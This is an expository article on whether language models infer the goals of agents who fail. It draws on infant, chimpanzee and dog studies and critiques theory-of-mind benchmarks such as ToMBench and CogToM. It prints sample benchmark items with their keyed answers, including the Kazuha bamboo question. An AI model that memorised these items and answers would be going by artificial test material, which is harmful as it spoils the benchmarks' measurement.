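# Testing whether language models attribute goals to agents who fail

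## What it means to attribute a goal to someone who fails

Goal attribution is inferring from someone's behaviour what they are trying to bring about. It is part of theory of mind, the ability to ascribe mental states such as goals, beliefs and desires, and to use them to explain and predict behaviour. David Premack and Guy Woodruff coined that term in the 1970s, in a paper on whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind, and developmental psychologists have since studied it extensively in children. Researchers now run similar tests on language models, the programs behind AI chatbots and agents, which learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next.

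Most of these tests concern people who hold mistaken beliefs, and far fewer concern people who fail. An action fails when it does not produce the result the agent was pursuing. Unlike a successful action, a failed one therefore lets a tester distinguish the agent's goal from the outcome.

### One jar, five descriptions

A woman twists the lid of a jar, her hand slips, and she puts the jar down.

Suppose a woman tries to open a jar and fails. A camera would record her movement, in which her fingers close round the lid, her wrist turns, and her hand slides off. The outcome is a closed jar on the counter. Her goal is an open jar, which appears nowhere in the scene, so the observer has to infer it.

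Ma, Sansom and colleagues (2023), in *Towards A Holistic Landscape of Situated Theory of Mind*, define intentions as choices with commitment, usually tied to concrete actions towards a goal, and desires as motivational states that need not involve commitment. A woman who tried and failed to twist open a jar of jam intended to open that jar, but her desire for jam began before she touched it. Once she puts the jar down, she may well no longer intend to open it but still want the jam just as much, which is why she would usually welcome an onlooker's offer to try.

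The goal and the action also vary independently. She could pursue the same goal by running the lid under hot water, and someone else could grip and twist in much the same way to close the jar.

Nobody can observe a goal directly. Ma and colleagues point out that people have privileged access to their own mental states, while everyone else has to infer them from behaviour. A test therefore also has to be indirect, using situations where the right answer depends on the mental state and can't be worked out from an easier cue.

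### Why success tells a tester so little

Suppose the lid had come off while two observers watched. The first works out what people are trying to do, while the second reports whatever happened at the end as the goal. If a tester asks what the woman was trying to do, both will say she was trying to open the jar. The tester can't tell the observers apart using any number of successful jar-openings, because the goal and the outcome are the same every time.

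When her hand slips, the first observer still says that she was trying to open the jar, but the second says that she was trying to put a closed jar on the counter.

False-belief tests apply the same method to beliefs instead of goals. In the best-known version, a doll called Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, another doll moves it to a box, and the child has to say where Sally will look when she comes back. If nobody had moved the marble, a child could answer correctly just by naming its real location. Moving it makes Sally's belief differ from reality, just as the slip makes the woman's result differ from what she wanted.

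For language models, such tests are usually benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with agreed answers, so anyone can score a new model and compare it with older ones. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Sarıtaş, Tezören and Durmazkeser, 2025) found that 39 of the 49 papers that experimented with language models in this area reported automated scores such as accuracy. A common format is the multiple-choice item. *ToMBench* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines this as a story, a question and several options, one of which is correct. Chance level is the average score from blind guessing, which is 50% with two options and 25% with four.

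Invented figures can illustrate how much evidence one test item provides. Suppose a model that uses the agent's goal answers 95% of jar questions correctly, whether or not the lid comes off. A model that uses only the outcome also scores 95% when the lid comes off, so a correct answer doesn't help distinguish the two. If the agent's hand slips instead, and none of the four options mentions the closed jar on the counter, the outcome-based model has to guess and scores 25%. A correct answer is then 0.95/0.25 = 3.8 times as likely from the goal-based model, which makes it evidence of goal attribution. If one of the wrong options describes the actual outcome, the ratio is much higher, because the outcome-based model will pick that option nearly every time.

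A model could still answer correctly without using anything this particular woman did, if it has learned that people who handle jar lids generally want the jar open. Showing a failed attempt prevents the model from inferring the goal from the outcome, but test-makers need other controls to prevent it from inferring the goal from the jar.

### Six causes of failure

How much a failure says about a goal depends on why it happened.

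| Cause | Example | The goal of opening the jar |
|---|---|---|
| Slip of execution | Her wet hand slides off the lid. | Stands |
| Outside obstacle | Dried jam has glued the lid to the rim. | Stands |
| Lack of ability | Her grip is too weak for a new lid. | Stands |
| False belief | She turns the lid clockwise, convinced that this loosens it. | Stands, though the movement suggests the opposite goal |
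| Poor planning | She butters the toast first, and her greasy fingers cannot hold the lid. | Stands |
| Change of mind | Halfway through she remembers that dinner is in ten minutes, and stops. | Lapses |

Only the change of mind is evidence against her having the goal now, and even in that case she wanted the jar open when she began.

False belief is the awkward case among the other five. An agent who twists the lid clockwise to open it is doing exactly what someone tightening it would do, so an observer who ignores her false belief will infer the opposite goal. A test item based on this kind of failure requires inferring both the belief and the goal, and a wrong answer does not show which inference was wrong. An agent who plans poorly still has the goal, but her actions are weaker evidence of it. Observers infer goals partly by assuming that people act roughly sensibly to reach them, so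 the worse the plan, the less it looks like something anyone would do for that goal.

One cause can also lead to another. A person with a weak grip, for example, will change her mind after enough failed twists. This makes the end of the original scene hard to interpret. The slip is no evidence against the goal, and putting the jar down is only weak evidence, because people also put jars down to fetch a cloth. If she then turns on the hot tap, she still has the goal, but if she closes the cupboard and leaves the kitchen, she has probably given it up. If the story stops at the counter, a test-writer can fairly ask what she *was* trying to do, because the answer is the same under all six causes, but the story doesn't settle what she is trying to do *now*.

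Tong, Yue and colleagues (2026) include a task in *CogToM*, a benchmark of 46 tasks drawn largely from psychology, that tests whether a model recognises that a person's original desire persists after something interrupts their plan. They classify the task under desires rather than intentions, which fits the distinction drawn above.

### Where failed actions sit among the tests

The classification that most benchmark-builders borrow does not sort failures by cause. It is called ATOMS, for Abilities in Theory of Mind Space, and it comes from Beaudoin, Leblanc and colleagues (2020), in *Systematic Review and Inventory of Theory of Mind Measures for Young Children*. They went through 830 studies that included children under six, identified 220 distinct measures, and found seven categories of things that the measures test: emotions, desires, intentions, percepts (what someone sees or hears), knowledge,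 beliefs, and non-literal communication such as sarcasm and white lies. Under intentions they list five abilities:

- completion of failed actions: understanding what someone meant to do, and showing it by completing the act
- discrepant intentions: understanding that different intentions can lie behind identical actions or results
- prediction of actions: predicting what people will do from what they intend
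- intention attribution to visual figures: the tendency to see intentions in ambiguous figures
- intentions explanations: giving a plausible intention for an observed social event

The first ability has only one measure, a procedure that the psychologist Andrew Meltzoff published in 1995. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) describes the whole category as ascribing intentions to people and distinguishing those intentions from their actions. When an action fails, an observer cannot avoid making that distinction.

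Later benchmarks reuse the ATOMS categories, so the table below compares the benchmarks' contents with the research on children. The first row counts articles, some of which fall into several categories, and the other two count questions.

| | Total | Beliefs | Intentions | Completion of failed actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studies of children (Beaudoin and colleagues) | 830 | 627 (75.5%) | 36 (4.3%) | 12 (1.4%) |
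| ToMBench (Chen and colleagues) | 2,860 | 882 (30.8%) | 340 (11.9%) | 20 (0.7%) |
| CogToM (Tong and colleagues) | 8,513 | 2,071 (24.3%) | 1,303 (15.3%) | 105 (1.2%) |

The row for children probably overstates the gap. Beaudoin and colleagues searched the databases for "false belief" and "belief attribution", but not for any phrase that names intentions or goals. They also left out imitation because they treated it as a precursor of theory of mind, and an infant who completes someone else's failed act is doing something close to imitation.

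Few benchmarks cover failed actions. ToMBench is based on eight established psychological tasks, none of which involves them. Chen and colleagues wrote at least 20 extra questions for each ability the tasks missed, and exactly 20 for failed actions. Tong and colleagues compared 11 earlier benchmarks and found that nine covered false beliefs about an object's location, but only ToMBench covered the completion of failed actions.

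Surveys disagree about whether tests of *intentions* in general are lacking. Ma and colleagues, reviewing benchmarks in 2023, found that researchers had concentrated overwhelmingly on intentions and beliefs. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, list 13 benchmarks, all covering beliefs and five covering intentions. The two surveys cover different kinds of benchmarks. The 2023 list includes cartoons, grid worlds and simulated 3D environments, where working out what an agent is heading for is a natural task, while the 2025 list consists mainly of recent benchmarks built on stories. Across a wider set of 58 papers, Sarıtaş and colleagues report that most of the work used false-belief tests.

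The label "intentions" also covers many questions that have nothing to do with failure. In ToMBench, 260 of the 340 intention questions ask for explanations of intentions, as do 723 of the 1,303 in CogToM. Many of these are about what a speaker means by a hint or a figure of speech. A model could answer all of those correctly without being tested on someone who tries to do something and fails.

The table also undercounts failures somewhat, because it leaves out some cases in a separate CogToM task. That task has 186 questions on whether the harm a person intended matches the harm that followed, and someone who means harm and does none has failed too. ATOMS classifies such cases as discrepant intentions. Adding all 186 questions to the 105 in the table would raise the share to only 3.4%.

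The imbalance exists partly because the field grew out of one experiment. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) describes four current benchmarks as extensions of the classical false-belief task: one drops giveaway words such as "believes", one nests beliefs inside beliefs, one lets beliefs change over time, and one gives several characters different information. According to *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026), modern benchmarks commonly present an ordered series of events that changes what agents can observe or remember. A story about a stuck lid needs no such changes, because everyone in the kitchen can see everything and only the woman's goal is hidden. Making a false-belief story longer or more complicated will not test whether a model can infer that kind of goal.

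Small sets of questions also make scores less precise. On 20 four-option questions, a model that guesses at random gets five right on average, and gets nine or more right about 4% of the time. A model that scores 75% on those 20 questions could plausibly have a true accuracy between just over 50% and about 90%. A score of 75% on ToMBench's 882 belief questions would have a margin of error of about three points either way.

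## Completing a failed action: the infant experiment and its text versions

ATOMS lists one measure for completing failed actions, which comes from an experiment on children too young to answer questions. Most tests of theory of mind at the time relied on what children said, so they were hard to use with children under about two and a half. *Understanding the Intentions of Others* (Meltzoff, 1995) instead relied on toddlers' habit of copying adults. An adult tried three times to do something with a toy, failed each time, and then put the toy in front of the child. The child could copy the failed movement, play with the toy in some other way, or do what the adult had failed to do. This last act, which the child had never seen, is called the target act, and this kind of test is called a re-enactment test.

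### Five toys and four groups

Meltzoff had the five toys specially made, so no child could have played with them before.

| Toy | Target act | How the adult failed |
|---|---|---|
| Dumbbell made of two tightly joined halves | Pull it apart | One hand slipped off the end |
| Box with a sunken button, and a stick | Press the button with the stick, which sounds a buzzer | The stick came down beside the button |
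| Prong on an upright board, and a nylon loop | Hang the loop on the prong | The loop dropped to the table |
| Cylinder and a string of beads | Lower the beads into the cylinder | The beads fell outside |
| Plastic square with a hole, and a short post | Fit the square over the post | The hole missed the post |

The misses did not get progressively closer to success. For example, the stick landed to the left of the button, then to the right, then too high. A child who was only continuing the pattern might have expected the stick to land too low next. The adult said nothing about the task and didn't look disappointed.

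Forty 18-month-olds took part, ten in each of four groups. One group watched the adult complete every target act, and another watched him fail. A third group watched him handle the toys for just as long without attempting the target act, for instance by sliding the stick along the top of the box. The fourth group saw no demonstration. Every child then had 20 seconds with each toy, and a scorer who didn't know which group each child was in watched the recordings.

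| What the children saw | Mean target acts, out of 5 | Share of trials |
|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts | 4.00 | 80% |
| Completed target acts | 3.80 | 76% |
| No demonstration | 1.20 | 24% |
| Handling only | 1.00 | 20% |

Children who had seen only failed attempts did as well as children who had seen the completed act, and both groups did far better than the two control groups. They were also about as quick, taking five seconds on average compared with four. Meltzoff found no sign in the recordings that they reached the target act by trial and error. Practice doesn't explain the result either, because with the first toy, eight of the ten children in each of the first two groups produced the target act, compared with five of the 20 controls.

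After watching failed attempts, only five children in ten fitted the plastic square over the post, while eight or nine in ten completed the target act with each of the other toys. Meltzoff attributed the difference to poor dexterity, because only four of the ten children who had watched the adult succeed could fit the square themselves. A toddler can therefore do badly on a re-enactment test for reasons unrelated to understanding goals.

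### The same movements from a machine

Perhaps seeing anything slide off the end of a dumbbell, whether a hand or a machine, suggests pulling it apart. To test this, Meltzoff built a device with two mechanical arms that ended in pincers. The pincers gripped the dumbbell, moved outwards and slipped off, and a spring closed them as they came free, as fingers would close. Thirty 18-month-olds watched the device, and another thirty watched a woman make the same movements.

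Eighteen of the children who watched the woman (60%) pulled the dumbbell apart, compared with three (10%) of those who watched the device. Both groups watched for more than 98% of the demonstration, and no child fussed or turned round to a parent, so boredom and fear are poor explanations for the difference.

### From what the toddlers did to what they understood

The argument from these numbers to goal attribution runs as follows:

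1. The toddlers performed the target acts because of what they had watched. Without a demonstration, or after mere handling, they seldom did.
2. They weren't copying a result, because the failed attempts never produced one.
3. They weren't copying movements, although they could have. In the handling group, nine children out of ten copied at least one of the adult's pointless movements.
4. They didn't stumble on the target act while trying to copy a miss. Missing the post is easier than hitting it, and when a child's own hands slipped off the dumbbell, the child pulled harder.
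5. The movements alone didn't suggest the target act, or the machine would have worked as well as the woman.
6. The best remaining explanation is that the toddlers worked out what the adult was trying to do.

The machine is the weakest part of the experiment. Meltzoff used it with only one of the five toys, and no group of children saw it succeed. If toddlers rarely copy machines, they would have left the dumbbell alone even after watching the pincers pull it apart, and the result would be little evidence about whether they attribute goals.

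Meltzoff distinguished between the end point of a physical pattern, the goal of an act, and an intention in somebody's mind. In his view the toddlers had gone beyond the physical pattern, but the data couldn't show whether they attributed an intention to the adult or only a goal to the act. He doubted that they were thinking about what the philosopher John Searle calls prior intentions, which a person forms before acting. He thought it more plausible that they understood the intention in a purposeful movement as it happened, though either would count as goal attribution.

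### Could the toys have suggested the act?

A child given a string of beads and an open cylinder might put one inside the other just because they fit. Huang, Heyes and Charman (2002), in *Infants' Behavioral Reenactment of "Failed Attempts"*, argued that Meltzoff's controls did not adequately rule this out. Children who watched the failed attempts saw the beads brush the cylinder's rim as well as seeing someone try, whereas in his handling group the beads fell to the table without touching the cylinder.

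That leaves two explanations that don't involve goals. One is *emulation learning*, in which an observer learns what can happen to the objects and ignores what the adult is doing. The other is *stimulus enhancement*, in which the adult's movements only draw attention to the parts that matter.

Huang and colleagues made replicas of the toys and ran two experiments, each with 40 children in four groups of ten. The children were about 19 months old in the first experiment and 17 months in the second. To test emulation learning, the adult performed the target act behind a cardboard screen, so the children saw the toy only before and after the act. They only heard the buzzer. To test stimulus enhancement, the adult held the relevant parts about a centimetre apart for ten seconds and then put them back. He held the dumbbell, which starts in one piece, by its ends.

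The table shows the share of trials in which children produced the target act at any point in the 20 seconds, and the share in which it was the first thing they did.

| What the children saw | First experiment: any time | First experiment: first action | Second experiment: any time | Second experiment: first action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed target acts | 76% | 60% | 70% | 62% |
| Failed attempts | 54% | 32% | 44% | 24% |
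| Result only, with the action hidden | 48% | 26% | 39% | 16% |
| Parts held close together | not run | not run | 48% | 28% |
| Handling only | 25% | 12% | not run | not run |

Children who saw failed attempts did no better than those in the new conditions. Huang and colleagues put most weight on the children's first actions. Only those who had seen the completed act usually performed it straight away. Most of the others started by doing something else, which Huang and colleagues wouldn't expect if the children had understood what the adult wanted. These children seem to have explored the toy first and perhaps discovered for themselves what it could do. Huang and colleagues also prefer this account because it assumes less of toddlers, who would need to know something about objects but not what another person wants. They don't deny that reading intentions may matter when infants imitate people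 in everyday life.

This shouldn't be treated as a refutation, because the children in the hidden-action group saw the beads sitting in the cylinder, and the failed-attempt group never did. Seeing a finished result can prompt the act, but that doesn't explain how children arrive at the act when nobody has shown them the result.

Holding the parts close together is the better control, but it may still suggest a goal. Someone who holds a stick just above a button for ten seconds looks very much like someone about to press it. A child who reads goals would therefore do well in this condition too, so both accounts predict the similar scores that Huang and colleagues found. They acknowledge the related difficulty that the adult couldn't bring the parts together without making some of the movements that lead to the target act.

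The groups were also small, and ten children per group is too few to show that two conditions are equivalent. The averages and spreads in the second experiment give a 95% interval for the difference between failed attempts and parts held close that runs from about 33 percentage points worse to 25 points better.

Huang and colleagues found lower rates after failed attempts than Meltzoff did, 54% and 44% compared with his 80%. They suggest that their stricter scoring may have moved some near misses into other categories, and they can't rule out that their demonstrations differed from his. If their failed attempts were less convincing, the children would have had less evidence of what the demonstrator was trying to do.

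Meltzoff's experiment had already partly answered this objection. A machine moved the dumbbell much as the woman did, but few children who watched it pulled the dumbbell apart. Closeness of parts is also a weaker explanation for the dumbbell than for any other toy. But the machine was used with only that toy, and the other four are the ones whose parts visibly belong together.

Evidence from autistic children is hard to interpret for the same reason. Meltzoff thought it would be interesting if they had trouble with his test, since they struggle with other tests of understanding minds. According to Huang and colleagues, a 2000 study found that autistic children produced the target acts after watching failed attempts. Either these children understand goals better than other tests suggest, or a child can pass this test by learning about the toys.

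Toddlers clearly learn something from failed attempts that they don't learn from handling, since they did better after seeing failed attempts in both laboratories. It is less clear that they learn a goal. Settling this requires a control that keeps the objects and their positions and removes only the attempt.

### Younger infants

Francesca Bellagamba and Michael Tomasello repeated Meltzoff's experiment in 1999 with 12- and 18-month-olds. Huang and colleagues report that after watching failed attempts, the 18-month-olds produced the target act in 72% of trials, while the 12-month-olds rarely did. An inability to imitate probably doesn't fully explain the younger infants' result, because infants begin to copy new actions on objects between 9 and 12 months.

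Meltzoff had expected a result like this. He proposed that infants first understand simple body movements as intentional, then actions on objects, and later the use of one object as a tool on another. He thought infants begin to imitate actions on objects at around 9 to 12 months, and that their understanding of tools changes sharply at around 15 to 18 months. On that view, a 12-month-old might understand that someone is trying to grab a stick but not that he wants to press a button with it.

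But the age difference doesn't show which of the two explanations is right. Between 12 and 18 months, infants also learn a great deal about what fits into what and get better at fitting things together, so an infant who was learning only about objects would improve too.

One of Bellagamba and Tomasello's results does favour the goal explanation. They showed some children only the finished state, such as the dumbbell already in two halves, and these children produced fewer target acts than those who had seen failed attempts. Huang and colleagues reply that these children had never seen the toy in its starting state, so they had less chance to learn what had changed.

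### Twenty questions in ToMBench

Language models can't handle objects, so benchmark builders turned the procedure into stories with multiple-choice questions. Chen and colleagues wrote the ToMBench questions themselves, in Chinese, partly because GPT-4 could recite the classic Sally test on request. They took ideas from posts on sites such as Reddit and Weibo, had GPT-4 translate the questions into English, and checked the translations by hand.

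They tested ten models from 2023, once telling them to answer directly and once telling them to reason step by step first. Twenty graduate students worked through the Chinese version together to provide a human score. The table shows the percentage of the 20 questions about failed actions that five of the models answered correctly, and the average for all ten.

| | Chinese | English | Chinese, step by step | English, step by step |
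|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate students | 75 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-4-1106 | 60 | 75 | 60 | 60 |
| GPT-4-0613 | 55 | 45 | 65 | 60 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo-1106 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 40 |
| Qwen-14B-Chat | 45 | 45 | 55 | 45 |
| LLaMA2-13B-Chat | 30 | 30 | 50 | 45 |
| Average of ten models | 46 | 45.5 | 51.5 | 49.5 |

These scores are out of date, since every model in the table is several generations old, but they are still useful for judging the questions. The two GPT-4 models did better in different languages, although the stories are the same. GPT-4-1106 matched the students' score in English when it answered directly, but fell 15 points (three questions) below it when it reasoned first.

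Even a score of 18 out of 20 would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 70% to 97%, which extends below the students' score.

The students scored 75% on the failed-action questions, compared with between 95% and 96.5% on the other three intention abilities. After discussing any disagreements, Chen and colleagues agreed on the answers to all 20 failed-action questions, but the students chose a different answer to five of them, so something about these questions is unclear to people who didn't write them.

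In the example that Chen and colleagues print, Xiaohua is cooking dinner when his friend Xiaoli turns up with cinema tickets. Xiaohua says he must finish dinner first. His sister then offers to help with the cooking so that he can go, and he looks at the half-cooked food and hesitates. The question is what he does next after hearing the invitation. The options are that he carries on cooking, goes to the cinema, leaves the cooking to his sister and rests, or discusses the matter with other friends.

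In this story, someone interrupts Xiaohua, and he has to choose between two things he could do. He hasn't failed at anything, for example by burning the dinner or finding the door stuck when he tried to leave. Both of his possible goals are obvious, so there is no target act to infer and no mismatch between goal and outcome.

To answer this question, a reader must predict a decision by guessing how much Xiaohua cares about dinner, whether he trusts his sister to finish it, and how readily people in his position accept such offers. He has just said that he must finish, which favours the cooking, but his sister has since removed the obstacle to seeing the film. In the ATOMS scheme, this question belongs more naturally under predicting actions from intentions, or under competing desires. One printed example can't show that the other 19 questions have the same fault, but it does make a score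 on this category weak evidence about failed actions in particular.

### A sword, some bamboo and a cat

CogToM is closer to the original experiment and uses the same name for its task, "Behavioral Re-enactment Procedure". In Tong and colleagues' example, you are standing in a courtyard with Kazuha, who holds a sword in front of some bamboo. He swings, but the sword narrowly misses the bamboo and scratches a passing cat. Kazuha believes that he hasn't achieved his goal. The question is what you could do to achieve it.

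- cut off the bamboo with an axe
- crack a whip loudly
- kill the cat with a kitchen knife
- perform a sword dance in the courtyard

The right answer is the axe. The question is well made because each wrong answer matches something that really happened. The whip matches the noise, the knife matches the injury to the cat, and the dance matches the movement of the sword. A model that treats outcomes as goals could therefore choose one of these. The right answer also involves a different tool from Kazuha's, so a model can't find it by looking for the option with a sword.

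The question does reveal more than Meltzoff's adult did. It states that Kazuha failed, whereas the toddlers had to infer this from three silent misses. The words "narrowly missing the bamboo" also nearly name the target, and removing such cues is a separate problem for test-makers.

As with the jar, the objects alone suggest an answer. It is obvious to cut bamboo with a sharp blade or to drop beads into a cylinder.

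With 105 questions instead of ToMBench's 20, a score of 90% has a 95% interval of about 83% to 94%.

Pairs of graduate students who answered the questions independently chose the same option 95.79% of the time. This is better evidence that the questions are clear than agreement reached after discussion, as in ToMBench. However, the students had been trained on the task and were also checking for faulty questions, so the figure isn't a typical human score. An expert arbitrator later found real defects in 5.26% of the questions, which the team then revised or discarded.

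#### GPT-5.1 on both sides of the test

For 44 of CogToM's 46 tasks, including this one, Tong and colleagues wrote a handful of examples and had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 draft many more, along with the answers. They then tested GPT-5.1 and 21 other models on the finished benchmark.

The answer key for the failed-action questions closely follows GPT-5.1. On every question, at least one of the two students chose the answer that GPT-5.1 had supplied, so the students never agreed on a different one. This could mean that GPT-5.1 wrote clear questions and answered them correctly. But a model that writes a question also selects the wrong answers, and it is unlikely to include a wrong answer that it would choose itself. Reviewers can remove bad questions, but that doesn't make up for hard ones that GPT-5.1 didn't generate.

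It is unclear how much this helped GPT-5.1. It scored above 80% overall on the benchmark, but so did Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, and the openly available Qwen3-235B did about as well or better. GPT-5.1 also helped write the questions about whether a person who hasn't seen something can know about it, yet it scored only 62% on them. Any advantage may also extend to other models that learned from similar text and rate the same mistakes as unlikely.

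Tong and colleagues print exact figures for some other tasks, but for failed actions they only plot each model's accuracy on a chart. Llama-2 models from 2023 scored between 45% and 55% overall, while the best models of late 2025 scored more than 80%. These averages cover 46 very different tasks, and GPT-5.1 got 96% on hidden emotions but only 62% on knowledge gained by seeing. We therefore can't tell from an overall score of 80% how often a model would choose the axe.

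### Acting on a toy and picking an option

The toddler and the model both have to work out from a failed attempt which act would have succeeded, but the two tests differ in almost every other way.

| | Toddler with Meltzoff's toys | Model with the bamboo question |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of the attempt | Three different misses, without comment | One miss, and a statement that it failed |
| Objects | Made for the experiment | A sword, bamboo and a cat |
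| Possible responses | Anything a child can do with a toy | Four printed options |
| Success without seeing an attempt | 20% to 24%, measured with control groups | 25% from blind guessing |
| Other demands | Nimble fingers and a wish to join in | Giving the answer in the required format |

The most important difference is the range of possible responses. The toddler has to come up with the target act, which nobody has shown or described, while the model only has to pick it from four options. A model that would not have suggested cutting the bamboo might still select it as the most sensible answer. Tong and colleagues accept that multiple choice may miss what a model would produce in an open-ended exchange, and that turning a visual test into text makes it less realistic.

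Nobody asked the toddlers what the adult wanted. If they worked it out, they used it to decide what to do with a toy. This is *applied attribution*, the use of an inferred mental state when nobody has asked about it. The question about Kazuha asks the model about his goal, so a correct answer is *explicit attribution*. The toddlers' test can underestimate them, because a child who understands the adult's goal may still prefer to bang the dumbbell on the table. The model has to answer the question about the goal, and its score can overestimate its understanding when the options or the wording help it find the answer.

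Random guessing is also the wrong baseline for a model that can read. Meltzoff measured how often children performed the target act when no one had attempted it, so he could attribute the rest to the demonstration. ToMBench and CogToM scored models on complete stories, so the models' accuracy combines inferences from the attempt with prior knowledge of the objects.

A control item could test whether a model relies on Kazuha's behaviour or only on the sword and the bamboo. In this version, Kazuha walks past the bamboo with his sword at his side, and the cat walks by unharmed. The question and the four options stay the same, with a fifth option for "the story doesn't say". A model that relies on Kazuha's behaviour should choose the axe after the missed swing and the fifth option after the walk. A model that chooses the axe both times is probably getting the answer from the objects.

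## Unable, unwilling or accidental: three failures that look alike

The adult in Meltzoff's study always wanted to pull the dumbbell apart, and Kazuha wanted the bamboo cut. But people also fail to produce a result because they never wanted it. An observer who treats every unfinished act as a failed attempt will attribute goals to them that they don't have.

Suppose a toddler reaches across a table for a toy car her aunt is holding, and half a minute later she still doesn't have it.

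| | What the aunt does | What this implies about her goal | If someone removes the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unable | She pushes the car towards the girl, but its string has caught on the table leg. | She wants the girl to have the car. | The girl gets the car. |
| Unwilling | She holds the car out and pulls it back whenever the girl reaches. | She wants to keep the car, or to tease. | Nothing changes, because there was no obstacle. |
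| Accidental | The car slips from her fingers and rolls under the sofa. | She didn't want the car under the sofa. | It depends on what she was doing with the car. |

The six causes of failure listed earlier did not include unwillingness, because an unwilling aunt hasn't failed. Of the three cases, the accident reveals the least about her goal. It shows that she didn't want what happened, but she could have been passing the car to the girl or putting it away on a shelf. When someone drops a toy while handing it over, researchers usually count this as inability, because the person still wants to give it.

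The girl ends up without the car in every case, so an observer who looks only at the outcome can't tell the cases apart. A good test also makes the movements similar, so that the cases differ mainly in the goal.

### Nine ways of not handing over fruit

Josep Call, Brian Hare, Malinda Carpenter and Michael Tomasello gave 12 zoo chimpanzees such a test in 2004. An experimenter repeatedly passed each chimpanzee pieces of fruit through a hole in a clear panel. On some trials he then withheld the fruit.

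Tomasello (2022), in *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes*, describes three unwilling acts in which the experimenter stared at the food, ate it himself, or teased the ape with it. The team matched each with two unable acts in which the food moved, and the experimenter looked, in much the same way. To match teasing, the experimenter either clumsily dropped the food, which then rolled back to him, or tried to force it through a hole that was too small. The three unwilling acts looked quite different, so an ape that noticed only movements would have had little reason to treat them alike. According to Tomasello, the chimpanzees grew impatient with the unwilling acts but stayed patient with the unable ones, which he takes as evidence that they understood the two goals.

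The results for individual acts are less consistent. *Unwilling or unable* (Völter, Lonardo and colleagues, 2023) reports that the chimpanzees begged and behaved assertively more often during teasing than when something blocked the food, but not significantly more than after a clumsy drop. They left sooner during teasing than during clumsy drops, but not significantly sooner than when something blocked the food. Each measure therefore distinguishes teasing from only one of the other two conditions. With 12 animals, the study could easily have missed a real difference, but the claim that chimpanzees sort these acts by goal depends on combining the measures.

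Behne, Carpenter, Call and Tomasello published a version for infants in 2005. The experimenter was either unwilling to hand over a toy, teasing the infant with it or playing with it herself, or she tried to pass it and clumsily dropped it. From nine months of age, infants reached for the toy more and looked away from the experimenter more when she was unwilling than when she was clumsy. Infants manage this earlier than Meltzoff's test, perhaps because they can show impatience without the dexterity his test requires.

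### What a dog expects from a dropped sausage

Völter and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 48 pet dogs in Vienna. For 30 seconds, a woman behind a clear panel repeatedly brought food, such as a slice of sausage, to a hole but failed to deliver it. Depending on the trial, she teased the dog by snatching the food back, clumsily dropped it down a ramp on her own side, or pushed it against a hole that a second panel covered. She kept a neutral face and said nothing. The dogs stayed closer to her and looked away less often when she was clumsy than when she teased them. A second group of 48 dogs also stayed closer during the clumsy trials.

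Learning from experience is a simpler explanation than goal attribution. Pet dogs often get to eat food that people drop, but seldom food that someone has just snatched away. A dog could learn from this to wait near a person who fumbles food, without knowing anything about what the person wants. Völter and colleagues accept that such learning may explain part of the result, although the dogs in their study could never reach the dropped food.

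The covered hole helps to separate the two explanations. A dog that responds to the woman's goal should treat the covered hole like the clumsy drop, because she wants to deliver the sausage in both cases. A dog that responds to its chances of eating should give up when the hole is covered. The dogs spent more time away from the woman when the hole was covered than when she teased them, which favours the second explanation. However, they also sat or lay down more during teasing than during either kind of inability, which favours the first.

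Völter and colleagues also tested whether the dogs would distinguish between a teasing person and a clumsy one in a new situation. For the second group, one woman did the teasing and another did the dropping, and each dog could then approach either of them. The dogs showed no significant preference in either task: 47% went to the clumsy woman first, and they chose the bowl she pointed at 46% of the time. Both women had also given the dogs the same number of treats between trials, which may have cancelled out any preference. Tomasello describes a similar result from before 1997, in which chimpanzees showed no preference between a person who spilled their juice by accident and one who poured it on the floor.

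A physical difference between the unwilling and unable conditions can easily confound the comparison. In *‘Unwilling’ versus ‘unable’*, Canteloup and Meunier (2017) tested 15 Tonkean macaques, which spent 34.8% of the time trying to grab a raisin from an unwilling person and 13.9% when a shutter kept her from delivering it. But the shutter also kept the monkeys' hands out, so a macaque that knows only that it can't reach through a closed hole would produce much the same figures. Canteloup and Meunier suggest that the macaques may have relied merely on movements, cues and an understanding of physical constraints.

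Species also differ in which person they react to more. Chimpanzees begged more from an unwilling person, while macaques begged more from an unable one (2.4 gestures per trial, compared with 1.6 for an unwilling one). Infants looked away more when the person was unwilling, while macaques looked away more when she was unable (47% of the time, compared with 32%). Researchers have interpreted all of these reactions as signs of sensitivity to goals. The results are good evidence that an animal can tell the two scenes apart, but much weaker evidence about what it thinks the difference is.

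### "There!" and "Whoops!"

Carpenter, Nameera Akhtar and Tomasello had tested accidents separately in 1998. As Canteloup and Meunier describe the experiment, infants aged 14 to 18 months watched an adult perform actions and say either "There!", as if she had meant to do it, or "Whoops!", as if she hadn't. When the infants had a turn, they copied significantly more of the intentional actions than the accidental ones, which they would have had no reason to do if they cared only about what happened.

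The weakness of this experiment is the exclamations. An infant may have heard "whoops" after plenty of spills and learned, without working out anybody's goal, that people don't want a repeat of whatever came just before it. Meltzoff's adult avoided the problem by making no comment. Völter and colleagues kept their experimenter silent partly because in an earlier dog study she had said "ha-ha!" while teasing and "oops!" while dropping the food. A story in which someone "accidentally" knocks over a glass gives a language model the same kind of help.

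Call and Tomasello's method relied on the movement instead. Children aged two and three, chimpanzees and orangutans first learned that a marker showed where a reward was. An experimenter then deliberately placed a marker on one of three boxes and accidentally dropped one on another. The children and apes chose the deliberately marked box more often. Canteloup and Meunier note that another team used a similar test with chimpanzees and got negative results.

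### From a reaching hand to an ambiguous prompt

Amanda Woodward's 1998 experiment with infants separates a person's goal from her movements. It doesn't involve failure, but later researchers have adapted its method for accidents. An infant watches someone reach repeatedly for, say, a bear on the left instead of a ball on the right. The experimenter then swaps the toys. Next, the person either reaches left again and takes the ball, or reaches right and takes the bear.

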